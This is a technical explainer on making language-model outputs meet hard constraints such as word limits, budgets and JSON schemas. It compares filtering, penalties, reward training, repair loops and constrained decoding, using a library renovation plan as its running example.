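The subtraction also has to reach back to earlier tokens. If the program has ruled out half of what could follow "0+", then "0+" itself should become less likely, because it is now a worse bet. For each token, the program therefore uses:

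```
new probability = model's probability × (share of continuations not ruled out after the token)
                                      / (share not ruled out before the token)
```

This correction keeps the valid outputs in their original proportions, as ordinary filtering does. Parys and colleagues also prove that the chance of success never falls from one try to the next, and that early tries remove, on average, at least as much probability as later ones.

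Neither ordinary filtering nor the older adaptive method produced 100 valid XML files within 2,000 tries. The new method took 440 tries, and a simpler version that excluded only invalid first tokens took 893. For 100 valid molecules written in a chemical notation, ordinary filtering took 793 tries, the older adaptive method 220 and the new one 183. The reduction was smaller for database queries, where about half of the outputs were valid anyway, and tries per query fell from 2.06 to 1.11. In one harder version of the database-file task, none of these methods produced 100 valid files with the Qwen models within 2,000 tries.

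The method would probably do little to enforce the library's word limit. It works best when a mistake shows up early and many failed outputs share the same beginning. If a plan opens with the wrong heading, excluding that first line rules out every plan that starts with it. A plan that is too long only fails at word 1,001, and two long plans almost never share their first 1,000 words, so excluding one leaves nearly all the others possible. The budget has the same problem if the cost table comes late in the plan. The stored beginnings also help mainly when someone needs many outputs from the same prompt, and the library client needs only one plan.

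### Penalties when choosing among outputs

A filter rejects every plan that is over budget, however good it is. A penalty lets the plan compete at a lower score. With quality measured from 0 to 1, a simple version is:

```
score = quality - λ × (overspend / budget)
```

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty for a given overspend. Suppose one library plan has a quality of 0.90 and costs $55,000, which is 10% over the $50,000 budget. Another has a quality of 0.80 and costs $49,000.

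| λ | Score of the $55,000 plan | Score of the $49,000 plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.80 | over-budget plan wins |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | tie |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | compliant plan wins |

Suppose a penalty term subtracts λ points from a plan's score for every dollar over a $50,000 budget, and a $55,000 plan scores 5,000 points higher than a compliant one before the penalty. The compliant plan wins only if λ is above 1. With the same score gap, a smaller overspend needs a larger λ: above 10 if the better plan costs $50,500, and above 5,000 if it is one dollar over budget. A developer who tunes λ on large overspends could therefore set it too low to prevent small ones.

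A penalty enforces the budget only if it outweighs any possible gain in quality. The easiest way to ensure this is to subtract a fixed amount, larger than the quality range, for any violation. With quality between 0 and 1, subtracting 2 would always put a compliant plan ahead of a non-compliant one, so the program would choose the same plan as a filter that keeps the best passing output. If every plan is over budget, the program still returns one, so the system needs to check that the plan is within budget before delivering it.

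A smaller λ makes sense if the client would accept a slightly higher cost for a much better plan. The budget is then a soft preference, and λ sets how much better the plan must be to justify each unit of overspending.

Schrader, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming*, built a penalty that is large enough in this sense. Answer set programming is a way of writing a problem as rules, from which a solver lists every combination that fits. The researchers had language models translate logic puzzles into such rules, one clue at a time, and scored each partial translation:

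```
reward =  1 / (number of answers that fit the rules)
        - 1 if the solver reports an error or warning
        - 1 if no answer fits
        - 1 if more answers fit than a set maximum
```

A clean translation that leaves one answer scores 1, and one that leaves four scores 0.25. A translation with a fault scores 0 at most, so a clean one always beats it. (The fraction is undefined when no answer fits, and presumably counts as zero.)

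For each clue, the model wrote five alternatives and the program kept the one with the highest reward. If all five scored below zero, the model wrote ten more or the program went back to an earlier clue. On 74 test puzzles, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained for the task solved 55.4% with one attempt per clue. Choosing among five raised this to 62.7%, and adding the two fallbacks raised it to 66.8%. With 25 alternatives, the model reached 69.2% but generated about five times as much text. GPT-4.1-mini, which had no special training, went from 39.2% to 55.4% when the program chose among five without the fallbacks.

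A third of the puzzles still failed, partly because the reward can't detect a mistranslated clue. A mistranslation that leaves exactly one possible answer scores 1 even if that answer is wrong, and beats a correct translation that leaves four possible answers. These models are old by late 2026, and newer ones probably translate more clues correctly at the first attempt, but the reward still couldn't detect any mistranslations they made.

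### A penalty for invalid outputs in training

A developer can also train a model on scores that penalize violations. This can make violations rarer, but it can't guarantee that any particular output complies.

*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) tested what such a penalty contributes. The models turned descriptions of business processes into diagrams in a standard notation. A valid diagram earned the average of three quality scores between 0 and 1: how many of 16 drawing rules it met, how easy it was to read, and how well it matched a reference diagram. Output that software couldn't turn into a proper diagram counted as invalid and earned −1 in one version of the training and 0 in the other. The table shows results on 105 new descriptions, with quality scores for valid diagrams only.

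| Model | Score for invalid output | Valid diagrams | Rules met | Readability | Match to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1 | 102 | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 99 | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.594 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −1 | 101 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0 | 104 | 0.750 | 0.964 | 0.547 |

The penalty made no significant difference to Llama's quality scores. Without the penalty, Qwen's rule score fell from 0.888 to 0.750, but slightly more of its diagrams were valid. Qwen had come to use one simple template for almost every description, and that template was easy to read and met about 12 of the 16 rules.

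Rombach and colleagues suggest that the penalty keeps outputs varied, because different processes need different structures to be valid. This doesn't fit their results well, since the single template was valid for 104 of the 105 descriptions. They also suggest that Llama had already learned to write valid diagrams before this stage of training, but only 36 of its 105 diagrams were valid at that point.

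The way the training compares outputs may explain more. It scores four outputs per prompt, subtracts their average and divides by their spread. Suppose three outputs are valid, with scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, and the fourth is invalid. Training then pushes each output up or down by an amount proportional to:

```
score for invalid output     0.8      0.8      0.7      invalid
          -1                +0.62    +0.62    +0.49     -1.73
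           0                +0.67    +0.67    +0.37     -1.72
```

Training discourages the invalid output almost equally with or without the penalty, because a score of 0 is already far below 0.8. That would explain why both models learned to write valid diagrams without the penalty. Removing the penalty mainly affects the valid outputs, more than doubling the gap between 0.8 and 0.7. Training then reacts more strongly to small quality differences, which might make it more likely to settle early on one pattern. Nobody has tested this explanation.

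The comparison is also uncertain because each version apparently had only one training run. As a check, Rombach and colleagues trained models with two mathematically identical rewards that they had programmed separately. A Llama model with no earlier training on diagrams produced 39 valid diagrams when trained with one reward and 88 with the other. The Qwen model in the table had similar results with both rewards, so its large drop is less likely to be due to chance. A developer should still repeat a run before attributing the result to a penalty.

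Giving a requirement more weight in the reward can also make a model meet it less well. Llama's rule score fell from 0.926 to 0.662 when that score made up three fifths of the reward instead of a third.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

Choosing λ by hand is awkward, because the right value depends on how often the model breaks the constraint, which changes during training. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, let the training adjust it. They wanted models that solve maths problems to use fewer tokens, and set a budget *B* for the average length. For an answer of *L* tokens:

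```
reward = correctness - λ × max((L - B) / B, 0)

after each batch:
    λ = λ + step size × (average length / B - 1)
    keep λ between 0 and a ceiling
```

Correctness is scored 1 or 0, and λ is the weight on the length penalty. If the budget is 2,000 tokens and answers average 2,400, they are a fifth over budget, so λ rises by a fifth of the step size and long answers are penalized more in the next batch. Once the average drops below 2,000, λ falls, and if it reaches zero, the model trains on correctness alone.

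The "max" sets the penalty to zero for every answer within the budget. When the researchers removed it, the formula kept rewarding shorter answers, and early in training the model's answers became extremely short and useless.

The ceiling keeps λ low enough that a correct long answer still scores higher than a wrong short one. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a training limit of 4,000, λ must stay below 1. Strict enforcement would instead need a penalty that outweighs any gain in quality. Liu and colleagues kept λ low because they wanted hard problems to get more tokens than easy ones.

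Training with a penalty term cut a small model's average length on four maths tests from 5,176 tokens to 2,462, while its accuracy fell only from 51.1% to 50.3%. Part of the reduction didn't come from the penalty, since ordinary training on correctness, with the same 4,000-token limit, cut the length to 3,484. With the penalty, the average was still above the budget of 2,000 tokens, and on the hardest test it was 3,976. The test questions differed from the training ones, and the model could write up to 32,000 tokens during testing.

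A self-adjusting penalty can also control properties other than length. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) uses one to limit how harmful a model's answers are. The penalty's multiplier rose while measured harmfulness was above a threshold and fell once it was below. Loosening the threshold made the answers more helpful but also more harmful.

Both methods control an average, which is enough for a company that wants to limit its computing bill but not for the library client. A model that writes 700 words for one client and 1,300 for the next meets an average of 1,000 and still breaks the second client's limit.

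### Rewards for the right length

*LARFT* trains models to hit the length stated in each request. Its reward is 1 for an exact hit and falls in proportion to the miss:

```
reward = max(0, 1 - |length - target| / target)
```

The researchers added a second exercise because they think models miss their targets partly through a poor sense of length. After the model writes a text, the program shows it the text again and trains it to give the correct word count. Failed texts can be used too, since their lengths are known. The exercise has full weight at the start of training, and this falls to zero by the end.

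Four small models were trained on 8,732 requests for texts of 10 to 4,000 words. The table shows the average deviation from the requested length on LIFEBENCH, as a percentage of that length, and excludes the longest targets.

| Model | Before training | Length reward only | Reward plus counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.8% | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 17.2% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.7% | 22.3% | 18.0% |
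| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.1% | 19.7% | 12.7% |

Counting practice alone barely changed how well the models kept to a target length, and it helped only when combined with the length reward. Fine-tuning on example texts of the right length made all four models worse on this test. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average miss nearly doubled to 60%.

The paper describes the effect on other abilities as marginal, with an average loss of 1.45 points. But Llama 3.1 8B's score on school maths problems fell from 82.5% to 74.5%, and training on the length reward alone caused a similar drop.

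An average miss of 10.8% is a large improvement, but on a 1,000-word target it would be about 108 words. The reward also drops very little for a near miss, since a text of 1,010 words scores 0.99. To meet the library's 1,000-word cap, a developer could ask such a model for about 850 words and filter out any plan that still went over the cap.

### Rewards for following checkable instructions

Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on the 25 constraint types in IFEval together with 29 new ones. IFEval therefore measures progress on types used in training. IFBench tests 58 types that were absent from training.

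| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 81.1% | 92.2% | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.7% | 89.1% | 31.3% | 45.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 61.7% | 74.5% | 16.7% | 44.6% |

The gains carry over to the unfamiliar constraints in IFBench, where they are larger in percentage points than on IFEval. But the trained models still failed more than half of the IFBench tests. Tülu's score rose from 7% to 48% on IFBench's word-level rules, but only from 45% to 53% on its counting rules.

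How well training carries over depends on the constraints in the training prompts. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training on prompts with up to three, even though the test prompts never had more than three. The numbers in the constraints also mattered. For example, models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models trained on a range that included those limits. A developer who wants reliable 1,000-word limits should therefore train on limits of about that size. Leaving out all length constraints lowered the IFEval score noticeably, but leaving out rules about upper and lower case barely lowered it.

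The training method made less difference on unfamiliar constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues compared using rewards during training with a simpler method that learns from pairs of one compliant and one non-compliant answer. Starting from the same model, the version trained with rewards scored 10 points higher on IFEval but only about 1 point higher on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints.

*VerIF* also found that training on some types of constraint improved results on some others. Its training covered length, keywords, format, content and style, with code checking some constraints and a language model judging others. Scores rose on most of IFEval's categories, including some outside those five. Removing either kind of check lowered the IFEval score, from 84.5% with both to 76.2% without the code and 74.7% without the model judge, even though IFEval itself is scored only by code.

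These results date from 2025, but the approach is still current. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (October 2026) describes training on automatically checked rewards as widely used. It adds that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, rates instruction following by IFBench's constraint scores alone. This gives developers a reason to train for checkable constraints, and a rising score may be weak evidence of how well a model meets constraints that no program can check.

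The training also lowered Tülu's score on AlpacaEval, a test of overall answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. To limit this drop, Pyatkin and colleagues tried adjusting the reward for compliant answers, adding 1 if a second model rated the answer highly and subtracting 0.5 if the rating was low. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but IFEval fell from 92.2% to 86.1%, and IFBench fell from 44.6% to 30%, which erased most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints.

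Training can reduce the number of tries a filter needs. If it raises the library plan's pass probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the average number of independent tries falls from 3.3 to 1.7, and at least one of five tries passes 99% of the time. However, if training also makes the outputs more alike, as it did with Qwen's diagrams, a retry would be more likely to fail after a first failure. None of these training studies measured how often a trained model's retries fail together.

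## Repair loops

A filter throws away a library plan with 1,140 words even if everything else in it is right. A repair loop keeps the draft, tells the model what is wrong and asks for a corrected version:

```
draft  = model writes the plan
report = checker lists every violation in the draft
rounds = 0

while report is not empty and rounds < 8:
    draft  = model revises, given the request, the draft and the report
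    report = checker lists every violation in the draft
    rounds = rounds + 1

if report is empty: deliver the draft
otherwise:          deliver nothing and say which checks still fail
```

Suppose the first draft has 1,140 words, no Risks section and costs of $52,400. The model adds the section and drops a $3,000 job, which lowers the costs to $49,400 but raises the length to 1,205 words. The checker now reports only the length. The model cuts the text to 980 words, and this version passes. The checker has to run every check after every revision because fixing one problem can make another worse, as adding the section did with the length.

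The reliability of a repair loop depends on what checks the draft. If a model reviews its own draft, the loop ends when the model judges that the plan complies, and it may have miscounted. *REPOT* (Mazaheri, 2026) points out that the model that made the mistake then also diagnoses it. A second language model can act as a separate judge, but it can also be wrong. If a program does the checking, the loop may fail to produce a plan, but it can't deliver one that breaks the rules as the program defines them.

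### When every report is correct

A revision can fail because the checker's report was wrong or because the model didn't act on it properly. Jiang and colleagues ruled out wrong reports by using only programs as checkers. They tested 19 models, including 12 open models that they ran themselves, on three groups of 480 short writing tasks. The exact-length tasks required an exact word count, between 10 and 500, and three to five given words or phrases. The wording tasks required certain words, sometimes at a given position or at the end of a sentence. The sentence tasks set the number of sentences and either banned some words or limited the length of each sentence.

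After each failed draft, the model received that draft and a list of every remaining violation. For length violations, the list gave the current word count, the target and the number of words to add or delete. A run ended when a draft met every constraint or after eight revisions. The table shows the share of tasks that selected models passed on the first draft and within eight revisions.

| Model | Exact length | Wording | Sentences | Final average |
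|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% → 99.6% | 71.9% → 99.8% | 96.5% → 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% → 99.0% | 52.9% → 98.8% | 98.5% → 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% → 96.2% | 51.3% → 82.3% | 96.9% → 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% → 79.4% | 33.3% → 50.8% | 71.3% → 97.3% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.8% → 70.1% | 44.8% → 54.8% | 77.1% → 97.1% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3% → 88.1% | 16.0% → 42.9% | 56.9% → 86.7% | 72.6% |
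| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% → 43.0% | 47.3% → 65.4% | 91.9% → 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% → 30.0% | 24.6% → 40.2% | 75.0% → 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% → 1.5% | 22.7% → 24.2% | 26.0% → 26.5% | 17.4% |

Even the best models almost never hit an exact length in their first draft, but the two strongest nearly always did after revising with correct reports of their drafts' length. GPT-5.6 Sol needed 2.2 revisions on average, whereas generating new drafts until one passed would take about 19 tries at its first-draft pass rate.

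A model's first drafts were a poor guide to how well it would do in the repair loop. Qwen3.7 Plus and Llama 3.1 70B both scored below 3% on exact length in their first drafts, but Llama finished the loop 45 points ahead. On the wording tasks, Llama finished 22 points behind Qwen. Developers should therefore test a model on the kind of constraint that the loop will enforce.

The value of extra rounds also depended on the task. DeepSeek V4 Flash's pass rate on exact length rose from 41% after four revisions to 70% after eight, while most models gained little on the wording tasks after the first few rounds. Jiang and colleagues let 144 failed runs continue to 32 revisions. Only 12 eventually passed, ten of them with Llama 3.1 8B. Another 19 ran out of room for the growing conversation.

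The library's cap should be easier to meet than these exact counts, since a model can aim for 900 words, overshoot by 90 and still comply. But the longest target in the study was half the length of the library plan.

### Differences in how models revise

To test whether some models succeed more often only because their first drafts need less fixing, Jiang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and three other small models identical first drafts for 240 exact-length tasks. Llama's final success rate was 42 to 77 percentage points higher than the other model's in every comparison. On drafts written by GLM-4 9B, for example, Llama succeeded 85% of the time and GLM 8%.

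A developer could therefore have one model write the library plan and another revise it. But the study checked only whether the revised texts kept the required words, so it provides little evidence of how well those texts read.

In another experiment, the researchers asked each model to revise the same texts once, adding or deleting between 1 and 50 words. Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90% of the time. Qwen3 8B did so 47% of the time and left the word count unchanged in half of its revisions. Qwen often failed to use length information that was present in its internal activity. A probe of that activity correctly identified whether the text was too long or too short 88% of the time.

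Larger models weren't consistently better at changing a text's length on request. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much when asked to delete words and to add too few when asked for more. Later training seems to matter more than size, at least for Llama. Before instruction tuning, Llama changed the length in the right direction only 31% of the time. Instruction tuning raised Qwen3 8B's rate by only 8 percentage points.

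The format of the feedback, which a developer can change in a minute, also had a large effect. On 60 of the exact-length tasks, Llama's final success rate ranged from 65% to 83% across three ways of presenting the same feedback.

### Getting stuck on an earlier draft

Models repeated an earlier draft verbatim in 85% of the failed runs on exact length, 79% of those on wording and 90% of those on sentences. Around half or more of the failed runs ended with the same draft three times in a row.

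The open models in the study always chose the most likely next token, which probably encourages repetition. But in a test on 60 tasks, choosing tokens with some randomness barely changed the success rates of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and Qwen3 14B did slightly worse.

Repetition also predicted failure later in the run. Jiang and colleagues examined exact-length runs that were still failing after four revisions, adjusting for each draft's distance from its target and other factors. The odds of passing by the eighth revision were about 95% lower at the highest level of repetition than with no repetition. This doesn't prove that repetition causes failure, but a loop can detect a repeated draft with very little computation. It could then switch to another model or start a new draft instead of using up its remaining rounds.

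When a model starts repeating drafts, one possible remedy is to delete the earlier conversation and show it only the request, the current draft and the latest report. The researchers tried this on exact-length runs that had started to repeat, 83 with Llama and 120 with GLM. The share of runs in which the next draft was new rose by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 for GLM. Most of the new drafts were still wrong, and final success rose much less, from 11% to 22% for Llama and from 3% to 8% for GLM.

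On the other tasks, deleting the conversation sometimes made repetition more likely. When the model responds to the first report by returning its first draft unchanged, the conversation contains the same draft and the same report twice. Deleting the earlier copies restores the exact prompt that led to the repeat, and in 199 of 209 such cases the model returned the same text again. A loop should therefore delete the history only if the resulting prompt is one the model hasn't already failed on.

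### Repairs that break something else

A model can also fix the reported problem but undo something that was right. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests revision under a growing list of constraints, using 307 household tasks such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit. In the main version, each task has about 20 hidden facts about the household, such as the lack of an iron, and about 22 hidden preferences, such as avoiding tools that generate high heat. The model learns of a constraint only when its plan violates it, and must then respect it in every later plan.

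GPT-5, the best of ten models, solved 68% of the tasks. Models averaged 0.8 violations per task of constraints they had already been given. Language models judged whether a plan broke a constraint, so some of these verdicts may be wrong.

Some plans met every constraint but scored too low on quality, for instance because they were physically unworkable. Liu and colleagues told four models which aspects of these plans were weak and allowed up to six more revisions. Accuracy rose by about 10%, but the share of plans that met all the constraints fell by roughly 40% for two open models and 20% for two proprietary ones. The researchers suggest that the models focused on the latest feedback and neglected older requirements.

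In a separate test, the researchers repeated all the disclosed constraints to the model at every turn. This typically raised the share of plans that met the constraints by 5% to 15%. For three of the four models, though, it raised accuracy by less than 3%, so it did little to help them write plans that worked. The researchers didn't test the reminders together with the quality feedback, where the reminders might have prevented some of the damage.

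Repairs can also break length requirements. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes long stories scene by scene, checks each scene against a record of the characters, events and timeline, and has the model repair any contradictions. The stories had to be at least 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 words long. With GPT-5, the system worked at 3,000 words but didn't reliably finish at the two longer targets. After the checks reported many violations, GPT-5 sometimes left the errors in place, or corrected them but broke the length requirement.

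Without the checks, GPT-5's stories averaged about 12,500 words at the longest target, so length alone wasn't the obstacle. Li and colleagues don't say how many runs failed, and they tested only 20 stories per length. The system worked better with three other models, at least halving their rate of contradictions in every case where they produced any without it.

### A travel planner with partial and full checks

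Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner*, directly compare checking one constraint with checking them all. They ran a repair loop on TravelPlanner tasks with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A program scored each plan on its budget, timing, route, variety and other constraints, and the model revised the weak parts. The loop stopped when the scores were high enough, when a round gained less than five points, after five rounds, or after 300 seconds.

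| | No repair | Budget checks only | All checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense constraints met | 88.9% | 81.1% | 91.9% |
| Plans meeting all of them | 35% | 35% | 55% |
| Plans meeting all the traveller's constraints | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Fully correct plans | 20% or 25% | 35% | 45% |

When the loop checked only the budget, more plans were fully correct, but the plans broke more commonsense constraints, probably because the loop saved money by substituting cheaper options that broke them. For example, a cheaper restaurant might already appear elsewhere in the plan, or a cheaper hotel might require a longer stay. The share of plans that met all the commonsense constraints didn't change, so many of the new violations were probably in plans that already broke at least one. This side effect disappeared when the loop checked everything.

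The size of the improvement is uncertain. Nimasha and colleagues give a starting rate of 25% in the budget comparison and 20% in the full one, although all the other starting figures are identical. They also don't state how many plans they tested. If each plan faced all eight commonsense checks, the starting rate of 88.875% is exactly 711 of 800 checks, which suggests 100 plans. But every rate for whole plans is a multiple of 5%, which would be natural with 20 plans and unlikely with 100. If there were only 20, the rise from 20% to 45% was from four plans to nine.

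The loop also treats the budget partly as a soft preference. Its budget score falls gradually from 90 points for a plan exactly on budget to zero for one more than 30% over, and the pass mark is 60. Judged on that score alone, a plan slightly over budget can apparently pass. A loop that enforces the library's $50,000 limit should end only when the costs are within it.

### Protecting what already passes

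Kulkarni, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *SBCO*, designed repair loops for the travel and shopping tasks in DeepPlanning. The travel loop protects the good parts of a plan in two ways. Its report lists the checks that the plan already passes as well as those it fails, and tells the model to copy names, dates and flight numbers exactly. It then compares the new plan with the old one:

```
if fewer checks fail, and every check that passed before still passes:
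    keep the new plan
otherwise:
    go back to the old plan
```

Under this rule, a repair can never make a plan worse on anything the loop checks, but the rule can also reject useful steps. If a library plan with a 1,000-word limit has 990 words and no Risks section, adding the section might bring it to 1,060 words. The rule would reject that revision, although another round could have trimmed the text. The report sent to the model should therefore include both instructions together, to add the section and to stay within the limit.

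A language model wrote the checkers for this system, and Kulkarni and colleagues tested them on plans that the benchmark had already scored. The system accepted a checker only if at least 80% of the violations it reported were real and it found at least 55% of all real violations. The travel loop was stricter and acted only on checkers whose reported violations were almost always real. The table shows results for GPT-5.4-mini, averaged over two runs.

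| | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| Travel, average of partial scores | 76 | 84 |
| Travel, fully correct plans | 28% | 30% |
| Shopping, required products in the cart | 83 | 94 |
| Shopping, fully correct carts | 50% | 79% |

The repair loop improved the travel plans on individual checks, but hardly any more plans became fully correct. The checkers for the budget and the highest-rated hotel were perfect, but the checker for reasonable transfer times found only 17% of violations, and the checkers for the restaurant closest to an attraction found none. A plan with an undetected violation still failed, even if the loop had repaired everything else.

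### Rewriting only the faulty part

A model that rewrites a whole document to fix one sentence may damage any of the others. ConWriter therefore sends back only the sentences that cause a contradiction, with a list of content to keep and changes to avoid. In a test on five stories per model, its checks and repairs raised token use to 3 to 13 times that of writing the stories directly.

Mazaheri's method, checkpoint repair, is for plans whose steps run in a fixed order. The model writes a sequence of moves for a puzzle, such as stacking blocks. A program carries out the moves one by one until it reaches an illegal move, and keeps the ones before it. The model then receives the current position, the last few valid moves, the legal options and the error message, and writes only the rest of the plan.

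One repair method raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 86% to 97% on 775 puzzles with reasoning on, and from 59% to 61% with reasoning off. The results were mixed when compared with asking for a new plan at the same cost.

To find out which information mattered, Mazaheri inserted a wrong move into 550 partly completed plans. When given information about the checkpoint, GPT-5.4-mini recovered in at least 30% of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in over 70%. For models given only an error message, the paper reports two different recovery rates, "under 3.1%" and 20.7%. By either figure, models recovered more often when told where the plan stood than when told only what had gone wrong.

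The library's schedule would suit this approach. If the painters arrive in week six, before the plasterers have finished, the loop could keep the first five weeks and have the model replan the rest. But we only know that the steps it keeps are valid, and they may have used up money that a later, essential job needs.

The word limit is different because no single sentence causes the violation. A developer could still reduce unintended changes by asking the model to cut 140 words from the Scope section and leave the other sections alone.

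### Letting code make the correction

Some corrections don't need a language model. *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for household robots that keeps a formal record of where things are and what each action requires. If the plan tells the robot to pick up a cup that is out of reach, the broken rule implies the correction, which is to move to the cup first. Code makes that correction and sends only the problems it can't resolve back to the model. Wang and colleagues argue that calling a model for the simple cases adds cost and risks new errors. In simulation, the system raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small model, from 41% to 92% on single tasks.

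Kulkarni and colleagues' shopping loop also relies mostly on code. To check whether a cart contains the right product, the checker often has to work out which product that is, so code can then add it. The strength of the model matters much less when code makes the repairs. The researchers applied the loops they had developed with GPT-5.4-mini, unchanged, to a weaker Mistral model. In shopping, the repaired carts scored 94.4 with Mistral and 94.6 with GPT-5.4-mini, although Mistral had started 21 points lower. In travel, where the model makes most of the repairs itself, Mistral rose only from 32 to 42.

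The shopping loop adds missing products but never removes unwanted ones, because the benchmark's match score doesn't penalize extras. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from carts with extra products that a real customer would have to remove before paying.

For the library plan, code could safely change the heading "Budget and costs" to "Budget", recalculate the total from the cost table, or delete a closing remark addressed to the client. Shortening the text by 140 words needs a model or a person, because code that cuts off the end would remove the Risks section. Code could also insert a missing "Risks" heading, but it couldn't write the text under it.

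## Enforcement by constrained decoding, counters, code and solvers

Filters and repair loops deal with a bad library plan after the model has written it. A developer can also restrict what the model can write, or have other software do the counting and arithmetic. How much this guarantees depends on how much of the client's request can be written as formal rules.

### Blocking tokens in a JSON plan

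Constrained decoding is most common with JSON, a text format for data with named fields. The developer supplies a schema, which lists the fields and the type of value each one holds. A short schema for the library plan might require these fields in this order:

```
summary      text
total_cost   number
risks        list of texts, at least one
```

Here are some points where the program would block a token:

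| Written so far | What the model might write next | Why the program blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | `Sure, here is the plan` | the output must start with `{` |
| `{` | `"title"` | the first field must be `summary` |
| `... "total_cost":` | `"$49,800"` | the value must be a number, not text |
| `... "total_cost": 49800` | `}` | `risks` is still missing |
| `... "risks": [` | `]` | the list needs at least one item |

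If the model has enough tokens to finish, the result has all three fields. It might look like this:

```
{"summary": "Renovate the village library.",
 "total_cost": 49800,
 "risks": ["None."]}
```

This plan is valid, but its list of risks is useless, and its total may be wrong. A standard JSON schema can't require one field to equal the sum of others, so if the jobs add up to $52,400, the model can still write 49800. The schema can set a maximum for a number, but a maximum of 50,000 on `total_cost` would make things worse, because the program would block the true total and force the model to write a false one.

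### Compliance, speed and quality

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) measured format and content separately. Five small models did 14 tasks each, such as extracting data from a receipt, with and without constrained decoding. The table shows the results with XGrammar, one of the two constrained decoding programs tested. The content score runs from 0 to 1.

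| Model | Valid format, free | Valid format, constrained | Content, free | Content, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.9% | 100% | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With constrained decoding, every output had a valid format and content scores rose. But there were only 14 tasks, so a single task can change a score by 0.07. The gains for Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini came entirely from the receipt task, where both models had written prices as text instead of numbers.

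Some errors remained. One task required a web search and then an email, but Qwen3-0.6B only did the search. Its answer was still valid because the schema required at least one action. A stricter schema could have required two, but the developer would have to know in advance how many actions each request needs. Llama 3.2 1B produced both actions and got full marks, although the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

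The delay from constrained decoding depends on the software. XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a schema and slowed generation by less than 4%. Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds on average, and up to 19.5 seconds, to prepare a schema, and it usually slowed generation by 9% to 13%.

Constrained decoding can be faster than unconstrained decoding. After the opening bracket, the only legal text in the library plan is `"summary":`, so a program can insert it without running the model. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested six frameworks on nearly 10,000 schemas from real software in *JSONSchemaBench*. Guidance, a framework that inserts forced text this way, cut Llama 3.1 8B's time per token from about 16 milliseconds to between 6 and 9.

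They also found that the frameworks don't support every rule that a schema can contain. The best handled twice as many schemas as the worst. OpenAI's and Google's frameworks had low coverage but nearly always complied with the schemas they accepted, apparently because they rejected rules they couldn't enforce reliably. These results are from January 2025, and support has probably widened since, but a developer should still check that the software enforces each rule in the schema.

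The effect on answer quality is less clear. Geng and colleagues report gains of up to 4% on other tasks. In *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025), a Gemma model scored 73% without constraints and between 73% and 80% when four different programs enforced the same schema. The scores may differ because the programs allow different spaces and line breaks, which affect how a model continues. But Chavan describes a 2026 study of somewhat larger models in which constrained decoding lowered accuracy on maths problems. A leading model in late 2026 would presumably gain less from format enforcement, since even Qwen3-4B made no format errors in Chavan's tests.

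### How blocking distorts the model's choices

Blocking can push a model towards answers it would otherwise rarely give. Suppose the plan's roof field may contain only "repair later" or "replace now". The model starts with "repair" 60% of the time, but it then nearly always continues with "slates", which the rule forbids, and with "later" only 5% of the time. It starts with "replace" 40% of the time and then continues with "now" 90% of the time.

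A filter and a blocking program treat these probabilities differently:

```
filter:     P(output) / total P of all valid outputs
blocking:   at each step, P(token) / total P of the legal tokens
```

| Output | Model's own probability | With a filter | With blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| repair later | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 8% | 60% |
| replace now | 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36 | 92% | 40% |

Both first words are legal, so the blocking program leaves their probabilities at 60% and 40%, even though "repair" usually leads to a forbidden answer. By the time the program blocks "slates", the model has already written "repair" and can only continue with "later".

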